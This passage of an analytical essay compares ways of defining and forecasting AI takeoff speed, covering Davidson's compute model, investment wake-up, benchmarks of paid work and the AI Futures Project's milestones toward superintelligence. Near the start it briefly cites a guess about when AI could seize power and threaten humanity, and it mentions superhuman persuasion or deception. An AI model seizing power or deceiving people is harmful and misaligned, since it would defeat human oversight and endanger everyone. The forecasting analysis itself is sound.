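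Pay is also a poor guide to which tasks are dangerous. The model can estimate when AI could readily add $10 trillion a year to GDP, but not when it will be superhuman at persuasion or deception. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guesses that AI would probably have to perform more than 70% of cognitive tasks before it could seize power and threaten humanity's survival, because fully automating an area such as hacking or military strategy takes many different abilities. In the toy model, AI passes 70% about two years and seven months into a three-year takeoff, so if his guess is right, most of the period he measures comes before the greatest danger.

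### Eight years, five years and three years

Davidson's 2023 summary gives central estimates of eight, five and three years for the same measure. They differ because each calculation includes something the previous one left out.

The eight-year estimate counts only the effect of human investment. Davidson assumes that AGI requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute than the 20% AI. At first, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, partly because developers use a growing share of the world's AI chips for one run. They can't keep increasing that share, so growth falls to about 0.4. Growth averages about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap takes about eight years.

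The Full Takeoff Model adds further bottlenecks to human investment, which lengthens takeoff to about 12 years. It also lets AI do part of the work of improving algorithms, designing chips and producing goods, which shortens takeoff to five years.

The three-year estimate allows for uncertainty about the model's inputs. Epoch AI coded the model and ran 10,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from between conservative and aggressive values (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). The program redrew the inputs if they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research on AI software and hardware. Many of the rejected draws combined an easily trained AGI with a wide gap, so rejecting them reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier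 to automate than other work reduced the median takeoff to about three years.

The exact median is 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 and a 90th percentile of 12.5. These figures count only the runs in which AI could automate everything by 2100. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the model's website, gives a median of 3.6 years for the same measure, possibly from a different version of the simulation.

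Davidson considers a wide range of gaps plausible, from one to eight orders of magnitude, partly because the evidence is weak. In humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolating that relationship far beyond the data gives him a gap of one or two orders of magnitude. But this puts intelligence on a single scale, and AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others. His estimate from language models is higher, at about five orders of magnitude. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and he guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size. The gap is wider still if AI can do 20% of tasks after training on problems that take seconds but needs training on problems that take months to do the rest.

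The compute needed to train AGI affects takeoff length even more. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 1e36 FLOP to about 1e31, the median takeoff length fell to 1.7 years.

His personal estimate keeps the median at three years but widens the range, with a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th percentile of 20 years. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI capabilities might jump. He also expects takeoff to be about 30% longer in general, because the model leaves out delays such as gathering data and moving people to new work.

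Davidson considers the objection that AI took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and checkers, so it would be surprising if it covered the human range in most paid work in less than ten years. He replies that the human range in these games includes amateurs, and that AI crossed the range of professional players much faster. He adds that investment in those systems grew more slowly and that they did nothing to speed up AI research. He still thinks the objection is very important to investigate further.

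### Why takeoff takes longer in AI research

In the same simulations, AI takes a median of 4.3 years to go from 20% to 100% of the tasks in software and hardware research. The median for the whole economy is shorter, at 2.9 years, even though the model assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate.

Takeoff takes longer when measured by AI research tasks because the count starts earlier and includes years of slower progress. By the time AI could automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already be able to automate 40% of those in AI research. Davidson thinks this would make AI research progress about 1.8 times as fast as it would otherwise be, compared with 1.3 times if the research share were also only 20%. A count based on tasks in the economy therefore starts when progress is already fast.

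The dates in *Monte Carlo analysis*, the website's table of results, fit this explanation. The median year for 20% automation is 2036.7 in research and 2038.3 in the economy. For 100% automation, the medians are 2042.9 and 2043.3. The gap between research and the economy therefore shrinks from 1.6 years at the startpoint to 0.4 years at the endpoint.

Subtracting these dates doesn't give the median takeoff. For the economy, the median dates of 2038.3 and 2043.3 are five years apart, but the median takeoff is 2.9 years. The median startpoint and median endpoint can come from different runs, and the dates also cover runs in which full automation comes after 2100 or never.

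### Looking back from full automation

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, answer the charge that 20% is arbitrary by looking back from full automation. Besides the efficiency of algorithms, the slides give median doubling times for world output and for computing power per dollar. The growth rates here follow from the doubling times for output:

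| Years before full automation | Doubling time of world output | Output growth per year | Doubling time of computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3.3% | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8.6% | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% | 0.3 years |

World output grows at close to its recent rate ten years before full automation and more than doubles annually once automation is complete. Under Christiano's rule, this acceleration counts as fast only if no four-year doubling of output comes before the first one-year doubling, however sudden it looks.

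The table gives growth at only four moments, so testing the rule requires estimating growth between them. Suppose the growth rate rises by a constant percentage each year between one moment and the next, and the last trend continues. The first one-year doubling then begins about 1.8 years before full automation. Output grows by about 84% in the four years before that, so it does not quite double. The first four-year doubling finishes about three months after the one-year doubling begins and nine months before it ends.

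Takeoff in the table is therefore fast if the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins, and slow if it only has to finish before the one-year doubling ends. AI Impacts used the stricter reading in its search for precedents, and that reading fits Christiano's wording better. Other ways of filling in the table give the same result, because output still falls short of doubling in the four years before the one-year doubling begins. It grows by about 74% if doubling times fall linearly between the table's four moments, and by about 92% if growth rates rise linearly instead. The result also depends on the reading when the rule uses eight-year and two-year doublings.

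This doesn't show that Davidson's model predicts a fast takeoff. The program calculated each median separately, so the figures for ten years before and one year before may come from different runs, and possibly no single run followed this path. The *Monte Carlo analysis* page gives a 74% probability of "slow takeoff" but doesn't define the term, so we can't tell from that figure either. To apply the rule properly, someone would have to test the path of output in every run and count how many runs pass. Davidson also warns that the growth rates are too high, because the model leaves out deployment delays.

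### Other measures of capability

The *Takeoff speeds report* also measures takeoff by cognitive output, the amount of mental work that people and AI do together. The unit is the number of remote human workers who would add the same value without the new AI. If a software team and its AI systems make as much progress in a month as 1,000 people would have made alone, their cognitive output is 1,000 remote workers. Takeoff starts when AI doubles cognitive output and ends when AI multiplies it by ten.

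In the simple version of Davidson's model, cognitive output is:

**L^(1−*f*) × C^*f***

Here *L* is human labour, *C* is AI labour and *f* is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. Without AI, cognitive output would be *L*, so AI multiplies it by (*C* ÷ *L*)^*f*. If AI does half of the tasks, it doubles output when *C* is four times *L* and multiplies it by ten when *C* is 100 times *L*. If AI does only 20% of the tasks, *C* must be 32 times *L* to double output. The startpoint therefore doesn't correspond to any particular share of tasks.

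Davidson likes this measure because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary capability level such as AGI. It also avoids dividing the credit between people and AI when each makes the other more productive. But someone still has to choose its startpoint and endpoint, and nobody can directly observe how many people it would have taken to do the same work without AI.

Another definition keeps the 20% startpoint but ends takeoff when the world can run ten billion AGIs. Davidson chose this number to mark when AI systems collectively have much greater cognitive abilities than humanity. Ten billion AGIs would outnumber people only slightly, but they could think faster, wouldn't sleep and would spend less of their time in education or retirement. In his simulations, the world usually reaches that capacity less than two years after somebody trains the first AGI.

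The measures give different takeoff times for the same simulated futures. The last row is the impact measure that counts from 5% to 20% growth in world output:

| Takeoff measured from | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of tasks in the economy | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| 20% to 100% of tasks in AI research | 1.6 years | 4.3 years | 14.6 years |
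| AI doubling cognitive output to multiplying it by ten | 0.7 years | 2.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 5% to 20% growth in world output | 0.7 years | 2.4 years | 12.2 years |

The longest median is about twice the shortest, but the uncertainty within each row is much larger. Replacing the measure would therefore change a forecast less than better evidence about the inputs would.

### Has AI reached 20%?

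In 2023, Davidson's simulations gave a 10% chance that AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks by late 2027. Checking this forecast would require an estimate of the share that AI can automate now.

He made a rough estimate of this share from the size of the AI market. AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to GDP to have automated 1% of cognitive tasks, and the valuations he found were between $10 billion and $100 billion. He concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1%, although he didn't know how reliable the valuations were. Because sales only reflect what people already pay for, this method will give too low a figure if companies are slow to adopt AI.

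Growth statistics have the same problem, and economists disagree about how growth relates to automation. In the simple version of Davidson's model, AI adds about half a percentage point of growth for each 1% of tasks it automates, if effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year. AI would then add 12 points of growth after automating about 24% of tasks. In the more cautious simulations by Potlogea and Ho, total growth doesn't reach 12% until AI has automated 40% of tasks. Their model, which *GATE* (2025) describes, lets users change how much AI and people depend on each other, how costly it is to expand production and how much is required for full automation. Each setting could change the share of automated tasks that a given growth rate implies.

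Two benchmarks from late 2025 tested AI directly on paid work. For GDPval, OpenAI chose 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief. Other professionals then compared AI's answers with those of human experts without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model when OpenAI published the benchmark, and it matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks in the public subset. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

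The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, produced a very different result. It tests AI systems on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

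Davidson's 20% lies between these results, but neither benchmark measures the share he defined. GDPval gives the AI clear instructions and the files it needs, so it leaves out much of the work of finding out what a client wants and correcting mistakes along the way. A tie with an expert on one well-specified task doesn't mean a company could replace the expert within a year. The Remote Labor Index is biased the other way, toward understating the share, because a project fails if one essential part is bad, even if AI could do most of the small tasks in it, which Davidson would count separately. The index also excludes work that involves talking to clients or working in a team.

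Both benchmarks report the percentage of their own tasks or projects on which AI succeeded, not the share of all cognitive work weighted by 2020 earnings. They also don't test whether enough copies of the AI could run to replace the people who do the work. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the 2025 scores don't show whether AI had passed 20% by October 2026. Researchers could estimate the share more accurately by sampling small tasks in proportion to pay and giving companies a year to adapt AI to them, but the results would then describe year-old AI.

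## Takeoff defined from wake-up, when investment in AI surges

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, wake-up is when powerful governments, large technology companies and militaries realise that advanced AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year. They then raise investment in AI as fast as they can, until it reaches trillions of dollars a year. In the model, wake-up occurs when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks.

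Davidson counts takeoff from 20%, not from wake-up. Wake-up is a switch inside his model that changes how fast investment grows, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* charts the year it happens separately from the length of takeoff. A forecaster could instead start counting at wake-up. Takeoff would then be the time between people taking AI seriously and AI being able to do all cognitive work.

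### What the switch does

These are the main changes at wake-up in the model:

| Quantity | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and equipment in hardware research | grows about 4% a year | grows about 17% a year |
| Labour in software research | grows about 20% a year | grows about 25% a year |
| Share of the world's computing used in the largest training run | rises until 2030, then stays flat | roughly triples every year, up to a cap |

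The change in the last row has the largest immediate effect. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that the largest public training run in mid-2022 used about 2e24 FLOP, while the world's stock of dedicated graphics chips could perform about 2e28 in a year. Davidson takes 10% of that yearly total as a realistic maximum for one run, for example 30% of the chips for four months. The largest run could therefore have grown at least a thousandfold without any new chips. He expected this possible increase to shrink to between tenfold and a hundredfold by 2030, because spending on training would grow faster than the supply of chips.

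If AGI needs only about 100 times as much effective compute as the 20% AI, this change could produce a very fast takeoff. One large buyer could cross the whole gap by buying most of a chipmaker's output for a year. Developers could avoid this by scaling up their training runs early, leaving no room for a sudden increase when AI becomes very capable. But Davidson warns that doing so might itself cause wake-up and bring AGI forward by many years.

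The jump in hardware research shown in the table takes years to have its full effect. In Davidson's model, progress depends on the total research done so far, and each doubling of that total doubles the computing power a dollar buys about five times. If the total grew at 17% a year, computing power per dollar would double roughly every nine months. But when annual spending switches from 5% growth to 17%, the total takes about eight years to reach even 10% growth. Davidson thinks this acceleration may be too slow, because spending could jump at wake-up as well as grow faster afterwards. The change in software research raises the growth of algorithmic efficiency only from about 25% a year to 31%.

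The growth rate for the tripling in the last row is also inconsistent. Davidson gives it as 72% and says that all his rates are continuous, but a continuous rate of 72% only doubles a quantity each year, and tripling requires 110%. The longer report first derives 110%, then uses about 75% when it adds up the growth rates. A tenfold increase in the share takes 2.1 years at 110% and 3.2 years at 72%, so anyone rebuilding the model needs to check which rate they are using.

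Davidson based the rates on comparisons with other industries. US defence research grew 15% a year between 1950 and 1962, and research spending at the chip designer Nvidia grew 19% a year between 2016 and 2021. He chose 22% a year for total global spending on AI computing after wake-up, based partly on munitions production in the Second World War. He calls these figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

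The 6% threshold is also a best guess. Davidson equates 20% of tasks with about $10 trillion a year, so 6% is worth about $3 trillion a year. He thinks wake-up will very likely come before AI can automate 20% of tasks, because investors would otherwise have to overlook a gain of about $10 trillion a year.

### Why a forecaster might start there

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's report, suggests making wake-up the default startpoint so that readers don't have to remember both that investment changes at 6% and that takeoff starts at 20%. The reviewer offered this only as a possibility, and also asked for more consistent definitions in general.

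Several of the model's growth rates change at once at wake-up, while nothing in particular changes at 20%. This is a better reason than convenience to measure takeoff from wake-up. His estimate of eight years for takeoff without AI automation already uses the faster growth rates throughout, so it describes the period after wake-up. Starting the measurement there would make this explicit.

Investment is also easier to observe than the share of tasks AI could automate. Listed companies publish their capital spending every quarter, and researchers can estimate how much computing power a training run used. If the startpoint were based on investment, forecasters could check within about a year whether takeoff had begun.

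Wake-up also matters to anyone planning a response, because the time from wake-up to full automation is roughly how long institutions have to act once they want to. A government that wants to regulate AI before wake-up may struggle to get attention, and once officials and investors are focused on AI, it may be progressing faster.

A 2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model measures "crunch time", the period from societal wake-up, when AI can automate a small but significant part of the economy, to full automation. It estimates that governments and companies may have one to five years in which AI is clearly the most important thing happening and there is still time to coordinate. The update recommends preparing for crunch time, for instance by drafting legislation that governments could adopt once AI systems clearly increase the risk from biological or nuclear weapons.

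The update's main changes are newer estimates from Epoch AI, in which effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, up from about 2.5-fold in the original model, and an assumption that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. With these changes, the model predicts full automation around 2030 instead of 2040, with a conservative scenario of 2035 and an aggressive one of 2026.

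The update's conclusion uses a different startpoint, defining crunch time as the period from 20% to 100% automation of AI research. This is meant to be the same period as takeoff from wake-up, because in the model AI can automate about 20% of AI research when it can automate 6% of the economy. If research were no easier to automate than other work, the two startpoints would be months or years apart.

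### Starting at 1%, 6% or 20%

The update takes two orders of magnitude of effective compute as the gap between AI that can automate 1% of tasks and AI that can automate 20%. It uses Davidson's four orders of magnitude for the rest. Neither figure gives the position of 6%, so it has to come from interpolation. Suppose each doubling of the share between 1% and 20% takes the same amount of effective compute. Then:

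gap from 1% to 6% = 2 × ln(6) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 1.2 orders of magnitude

That leaves 0.8 orders of magnitude from 6% to 20%, and 4.8 from 6% to 100%. The table uses two speeds. The first is Davidson's average of half an order of magnitude a year from human investment alone. The second is the update's twelvefold growth a year, or about 1.08 orders of magnitude.

| Startpoint | Gap to 100% | Takeoff at 0.5 a year | Takeoff at 1.08 a year |
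|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tasks | 6.0 | 12.0 years | 5.6 years |
| 6% of tasks (wake-up) | 4.8 | 9.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 20% of tasks | 4.0 | 8.0 years | 3.7 years |

At the slower speed, moving the startpoint from 20% to wake-up adds 1.6 years, and moving it to 1% adds four.

The middle row depends on the interpolation. If the share instead rises by the same number of percentage points for each order of magnitude, AI goes from 1% to 6% much sooner. The gap from 6% to 100% is then about 5.5 orders of magnitude, and takeoff at the slower speed lasts 10.9 years. Changing the interpolation changes the length of takeoff by 1.3 years, almost as much as switching between 6% and 20% did.

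These simple divisions leave out any acceleration from AI doing research. That acceleration would make the years before 20% a larger share of the total. The time in the first row is probably also too short at the slower speed, because half an order of magnitude a year is a rate for after wake-up.

### Problems with a startpoint that depends on people

Wake-up describes how people react to AI. Two worlds could have identical AI systems but different startpoints because investors in one were slower to notice. Hype could cause wake-up while AI can still do very little, and neglect could delay it until AI can do a great deal.

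In the model, investment always surges when AI can automate the share of tasks the user has set for wake-up. In the real world, investment could surge before or after AI can automate 6% of tasks, so a forecaster who starts takeoff at wake-up has to say which of these two events counts as wake-up.

There is a further problem inside the model. Changing the startpoint from 20% to 15% only changes which part of a simulation the forecaster measures. Changing the wake-up threshold also changes the simulation, because investment accelerates at a different time. A simple calculation shows how confusing this can be. Suppose effective compute grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year before wake-up and 0.5 afterwards, and keep the interpolation from the table above:

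| Wake-up comes at | Takeoff from wake-up | Takeoff from 20% | Date of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of tasks | 10.5 years | 8.0 years | 0.6 years earlier |
| 6% of tasks | 9.6 years | 8.0 years | (baseline) |
| 15% of tasks | 8.4 years | 8.0 years | 0.8 years later |

Takeoff measured from 20% is the same length in every row. If investors wake up late, takeoff measured from wake-up is more than a year shorter, even though full automation comes later. Someone comparing the first and last rows might wrongly conclude that AI progress is faster when people neglect it.

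So wake-up is a poor startpoint for comparing simulations, but a better one for measuring how long people have to respond, because a late wake-up leaves them less time.

### Has wake-up happened?

Investment has grown a lot since Davidson wrote his report. He put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year and guessed that companies spent between $10 billion and $100 billion on people developing AI software. In 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. But Nvidia alone took in $89 billion from data centres in the three months to July 2026 (Fortune, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion*, 2026), more than four times Davidson's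 figure for the whole AI chip market in a year.

The growth rate is more relevant to wake-up than the total. Davidson's continuous growth rate of 22% for spending on AI computing after wake-up is equivalent to about 25% a year. The four companies' planned spending grew three times as fast. That spending covers more than AI computing, and four companies' spending can grow faster than the world's, but investment seems to have already started accelerating.

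The 2025 update says that wake-up had not yet happened in early 2025. It describes wake-up as trillions of dollars of investment across the whole supply chain, whereas the investments announced by then were in the hundreds of billions, mostly for AI chips. This standard seems too strict. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, investment reaches trillions of dollars a year only after wake-up, and the surge begins well before that. The update makes a stronger point about chip factories, which in early 2025 had not yet expanded production much in response to AI. In Davidson's model, they have to expand, because companies can increase their share of existing chips only up to the cap.

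Training compute is less useful as a test of wake-up. According to the Epoch AI estimates used in the update, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, and spending on them grows about 2.5-fold. That spending growth is close to Davidson's initial rate after wake-up, which works out at about 2.6-fold a year. But training compute grew about eightfold a year between 2012 and 2018, when AI investment was tiny by comparison. Fast growth in training runs therefore doesn't show that wake-up has happened, because it can also occur when a few laboratories are scaling up from a low base.

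Governments have also started to treat AI as a matter for heads of state. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditing (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). These steps show awareness, but neither is an investment. Davidson had already accepted that governments knew AI was strategically important, but argued that their actions implied they greatly underestimated it. Talks and voluntary promises are weak evidence that this has changed.

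It is less clear whether AI could automate 6% of tasks when the surge began. The update assumes that AI could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024, with a range of 1% to 10%. In its central scenario, this share reaches 10% by the end of 2025 and 20% by the end of 2026. If 20% of research tasks corresponds to 6% of the economy, AI would reach the threshold around the end of 2026, after spending had already surged. But the update acknowledges that the 2.5% figure is hard to ground in data.

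Revenue also suggests that AI cannot yet do 6% of the world's work. Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, had revenue running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, according to a source quoted by Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Ten companies of that size would earn $650 billion a year, while 6% of the world's work is worth $3 trillion. Even allowing for slow adoption, and for customers who pay much less than the work is worth to them, AI would have to be capable of several times as much paid work as its sales imply to reach 6%.

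Wake-up, in the sense of an investment surge, had probably happened by 2025, and probably before AI could automate 6% of tasks. This fits Davidson's expectation that impressive demonstrations would wake investors up well before AI produced trillions of dollars of value, but it suggests that 6% was too high a threshold for wake-up. A forecaster who starts takeoff at the surge should therefore say that takeoff has begun, while one who starts it at the 6% threshold can't yet tell.

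The update has also weakened the argument that growth changes at wake-up, because much of the expected acceleration now happens earlier. To match recent trends, it makes labour and equipment in hardware research grow as fast before wake-up as Davidson expected them to grow afterwards. It also has total inputs to software research growing 2.4-fold a year, far faster than he expected after wake-up.

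### Investment without a switch

Davidson lists the treatment of investment among his model's limitations. The model doesn't represent the incentives of companies deciding whether to pay for research or a larger training run, and he calls its assumptions about investment before and after wake-up "hacky". It also leaves out the possibility that AI firms create a great deal of value but capture little of it. They might then be unable to raise money for much larger training runs even after everyone has noticed AI's potential.

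In *GATE*, investment responds to the returns that investors expect, so there is no need to choose the share of automated tasks at which people wake up. More computing power and better algorithms let AI automate more tasks, which raises output, and the output investors expect determines how much is worth investing now. Epoch AI built the model partly to study how much investment AI will attract and when, a question that users of Davidson's model must answer before they run the simulation.

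In his review, *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt said that GATE seems to better model how AI earns money through automation and how investors put that money into more chip factories. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed or skipped some sections, so this is an informed first impression.

GATE has no such switch, and its default settings gave $25 trillion as the ideal AI investment for 2025, about sixty times what the four large technology companies spent on all their capital projects that year. Either the model greatly overestimates the returns to AI, or investors greatly underestimate them. If investors underestimate the returns, they have only partly woken up, and GATE leaves out the delay that Davidson's switch was meant to represent, because it assumes they respond fully to expected returns. If the model overestimates the returns, $725 billion could be a reasonable response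 to what AI can earn, or even too much.

In GATE, investment has no single point at which its trend changes, so a forecaster can't use the model to date wake-up. They would have to start takeoff at a share of automated tasks or a rate of economic growth instead.

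## Takeoff defined from human-level AI or the automation of AI research

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines takeoff as the period from human-level AI to superintelligence, regardless of investment or the state of the economy. Takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches the general intellectual ability of a representative human adult and ends when it is vastly more intelligent than present-day humanity combined. Between these points, the system may pass what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which most of its further improvement comes from its own work.

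Many later forecasters measure takeoff from the point when AI takes over AI research or a large part of it, such as coding, which is closer to the crossover. AI could reach that point well before it matches people at other kinds of work, so this startpoint may come years before one set at human-level AI.

### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length. In Kokotajlo's summary for AI Impacts, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Christiano's labels differ, so a takeoff that is slow under his rule can be over in five years, which is moderate in Bostrom's terms.

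Davidson estimates that Bostrom's interval will last less than a year, counting from AGI as he defines it. His main reason is that AGI would multiply research effort on AI software by more than ten, when software efficiency was already doubling roughly once a year. If ten times the effort made progress ten times as fast, efficiency would double every five weeks and rise about a thousandfold in a year. Diminishing returns would slow this down. Davidson also says the question has not been his main focus. In Bostrom's terms, a takeoff of under a year is moderate unless it lasts only days, though many people would call it fast.

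Davidson starts measuring earlier because he thinks the bigger disagreement is about the period before human-level AI, when AI already has a huge impact. He also thinks a fast takeoff is most likely to begin in that period. This is a good reason to study the earlier period, but it doesn't make the later one less dangerous. The time people have before superintelligence is the sum of both periods, which is between three and four years on Davidson's central estimates.

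"Human-level" is also hard to define, because AI doesn't approach all human abilities at the same rate. A system could be far better than any person at recalling facts and still worse than most at running a long project. If human-level AI has to match people at everything, it will already be superhuman at many things when takeoff starts, and the remaining distance to the end of takeoff may be short. Definitions also differ in which human they use as the standard. Bostrom compares the machine with a representative adult and Davidson with a professional, so Davidson's standard is harder to meet and puts the start of takeoff later.

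### From a superhuman coder

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published with the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, refers to particular jobs instead of using the phrase "human-level". It measures takeoff from the arrival of a superhuman coder to the arrival of artificial superintelligence and gives a median of about one year.

A superhuman coder is an AI system that does the coding involved in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and more cheaply. The full definition requires that an AI company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and that each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A company with 1,000 researchers could then run 30,000 agents, which would do as much coding as 900,000 copies of its best coder.

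Three more milestones follow:

| Milestone | Projected date | Speed of software progress compared with no AI | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same speed and numbers | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
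| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

To get the dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed supply of chips and no larger training runs. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at each milestone, and ran a simulation in which the speedup rises from one estimate to the next.

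For the first gap, four years of human work would take nearly ten months at five times the speed and about two months at 25 times. The simulation's median is about 0.3 years, or just under four months, partly because the speed rises along the way and partly because the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher. Four forecasters from FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of 0.55 years for the same gap.

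Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes the coding part of research about 100 times as fast, but overall progress only five times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

In the forecast, the whole takeoff takes 13 months and covers work that would take people 118 years. Most of those years come from the last two gaps, where there is the least evidence. The 80% range for how long people would need to close the final gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025, the forecasters added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Quoting the one-year median alone is therefore misleading, because the distribution around it is very wide.

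### From an automated coder

The AI Futures Model replaced this forecast in December 2025. In the new model, takeoff starts at the automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates this milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

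A company could make that choice and still do best by keeping both, so the milestone doesn't require human coders to be useless. It also requires less efficiency than the superhuman coder milestone. An automated coder should therefore arrive first, and a takeoff measured from it should be longer.

The AI Futures Project divides progress into three stages. AI automates coding in the first stage and research taste in the second. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human AI researchers obsolete. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. This superhuman researcher is weaker than the one in *AI 2027* because it only has to match the productivity of the best researchers, not be 30 times faster and more numerous.

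The model has two possible endpoints. The nearer one is AI that matches or beats the top human experts at nearly every kind of cognitive work. Given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, the AI would have to be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. The 1.5-year estimate that Gan uses runs to this endpoint, which is close to Davidson's endpoint of 100% of cognitive tasks. If "human-level" means expert level, this takeoff ends at about the time Bostrom's begins.

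The further endpoint is superintelligence, which the model defines as an AI that exceeds the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model measures these gaps in standard deviations. If the best human is three standard deviations above the median, superintelligence is nine above it. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that capable, so nobody could check whether an AI had reached this endpoint by comparing it with real people.

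With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that it does so in under three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

Takeoff is slower than in *AI 2027* mainly because of a change in how the doublings behave. Both models track how much AI speeds up AI research. If each doubling of that speed-up takes *b* times as long as the one before, and the first takes *D*, then:

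**time for *n* doublings = *D* × (1 − *b*^*n*) ÷ (1 − *b*)**

In the *AI 2027* forecast, *b* was about 0.7, which is a doubling ratio of about 1.4. In the new model's median case, *b* would be about 1.2 if better research taste were the only source of improvement, so each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months when *b* is 0.7 and about 13 years when it is 1.2.

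The full model isn't as slow as the second figure, because the supply of chips keeps growing and better coding still helps a little. The uncertainty is large. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they get faster at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. The new value of *b* depends mostly on how quickly AI improves at research taste, which the forecasters estimated from how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

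In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed the model again to include training runs, because better algorithms only produce a better AI once a company has trained one with them. This change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also sets a six-month minimum between automated coder and expert-level AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unknown steps that can't happen in parallel.

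Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecasts of when takeoff starts more than their forecasts of how long it lasts. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for expert-level AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the time between the two milestones changed less.

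### From full automation of AI research

Other researchers start takeoff later still. METR's note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses "takeoff" for the time from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence and beyond. By that definition, the takeoff in *AI 2027* starts in July 2027 instead of March and lasts nine months instead of thirteen, although the forecast is the same.

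The research group Forethought mostly writes about an "intelligence explosion" rather than takeoff. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use the term for a rapid increase in AI capabilities that may follow once AI systems can design and build more capable ones. They consider three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software (the classic version), improves chip technology, or produces more chips. Fully automating software research closes only the first loop, so a forecaster who expects the other two to matter most would need a different startpoint.

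Forethought's main estimate for the software loop comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Its simulation starts when AI fully automates AI research. The results depend on how much this automation speeds up progress at first, how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into less than one.

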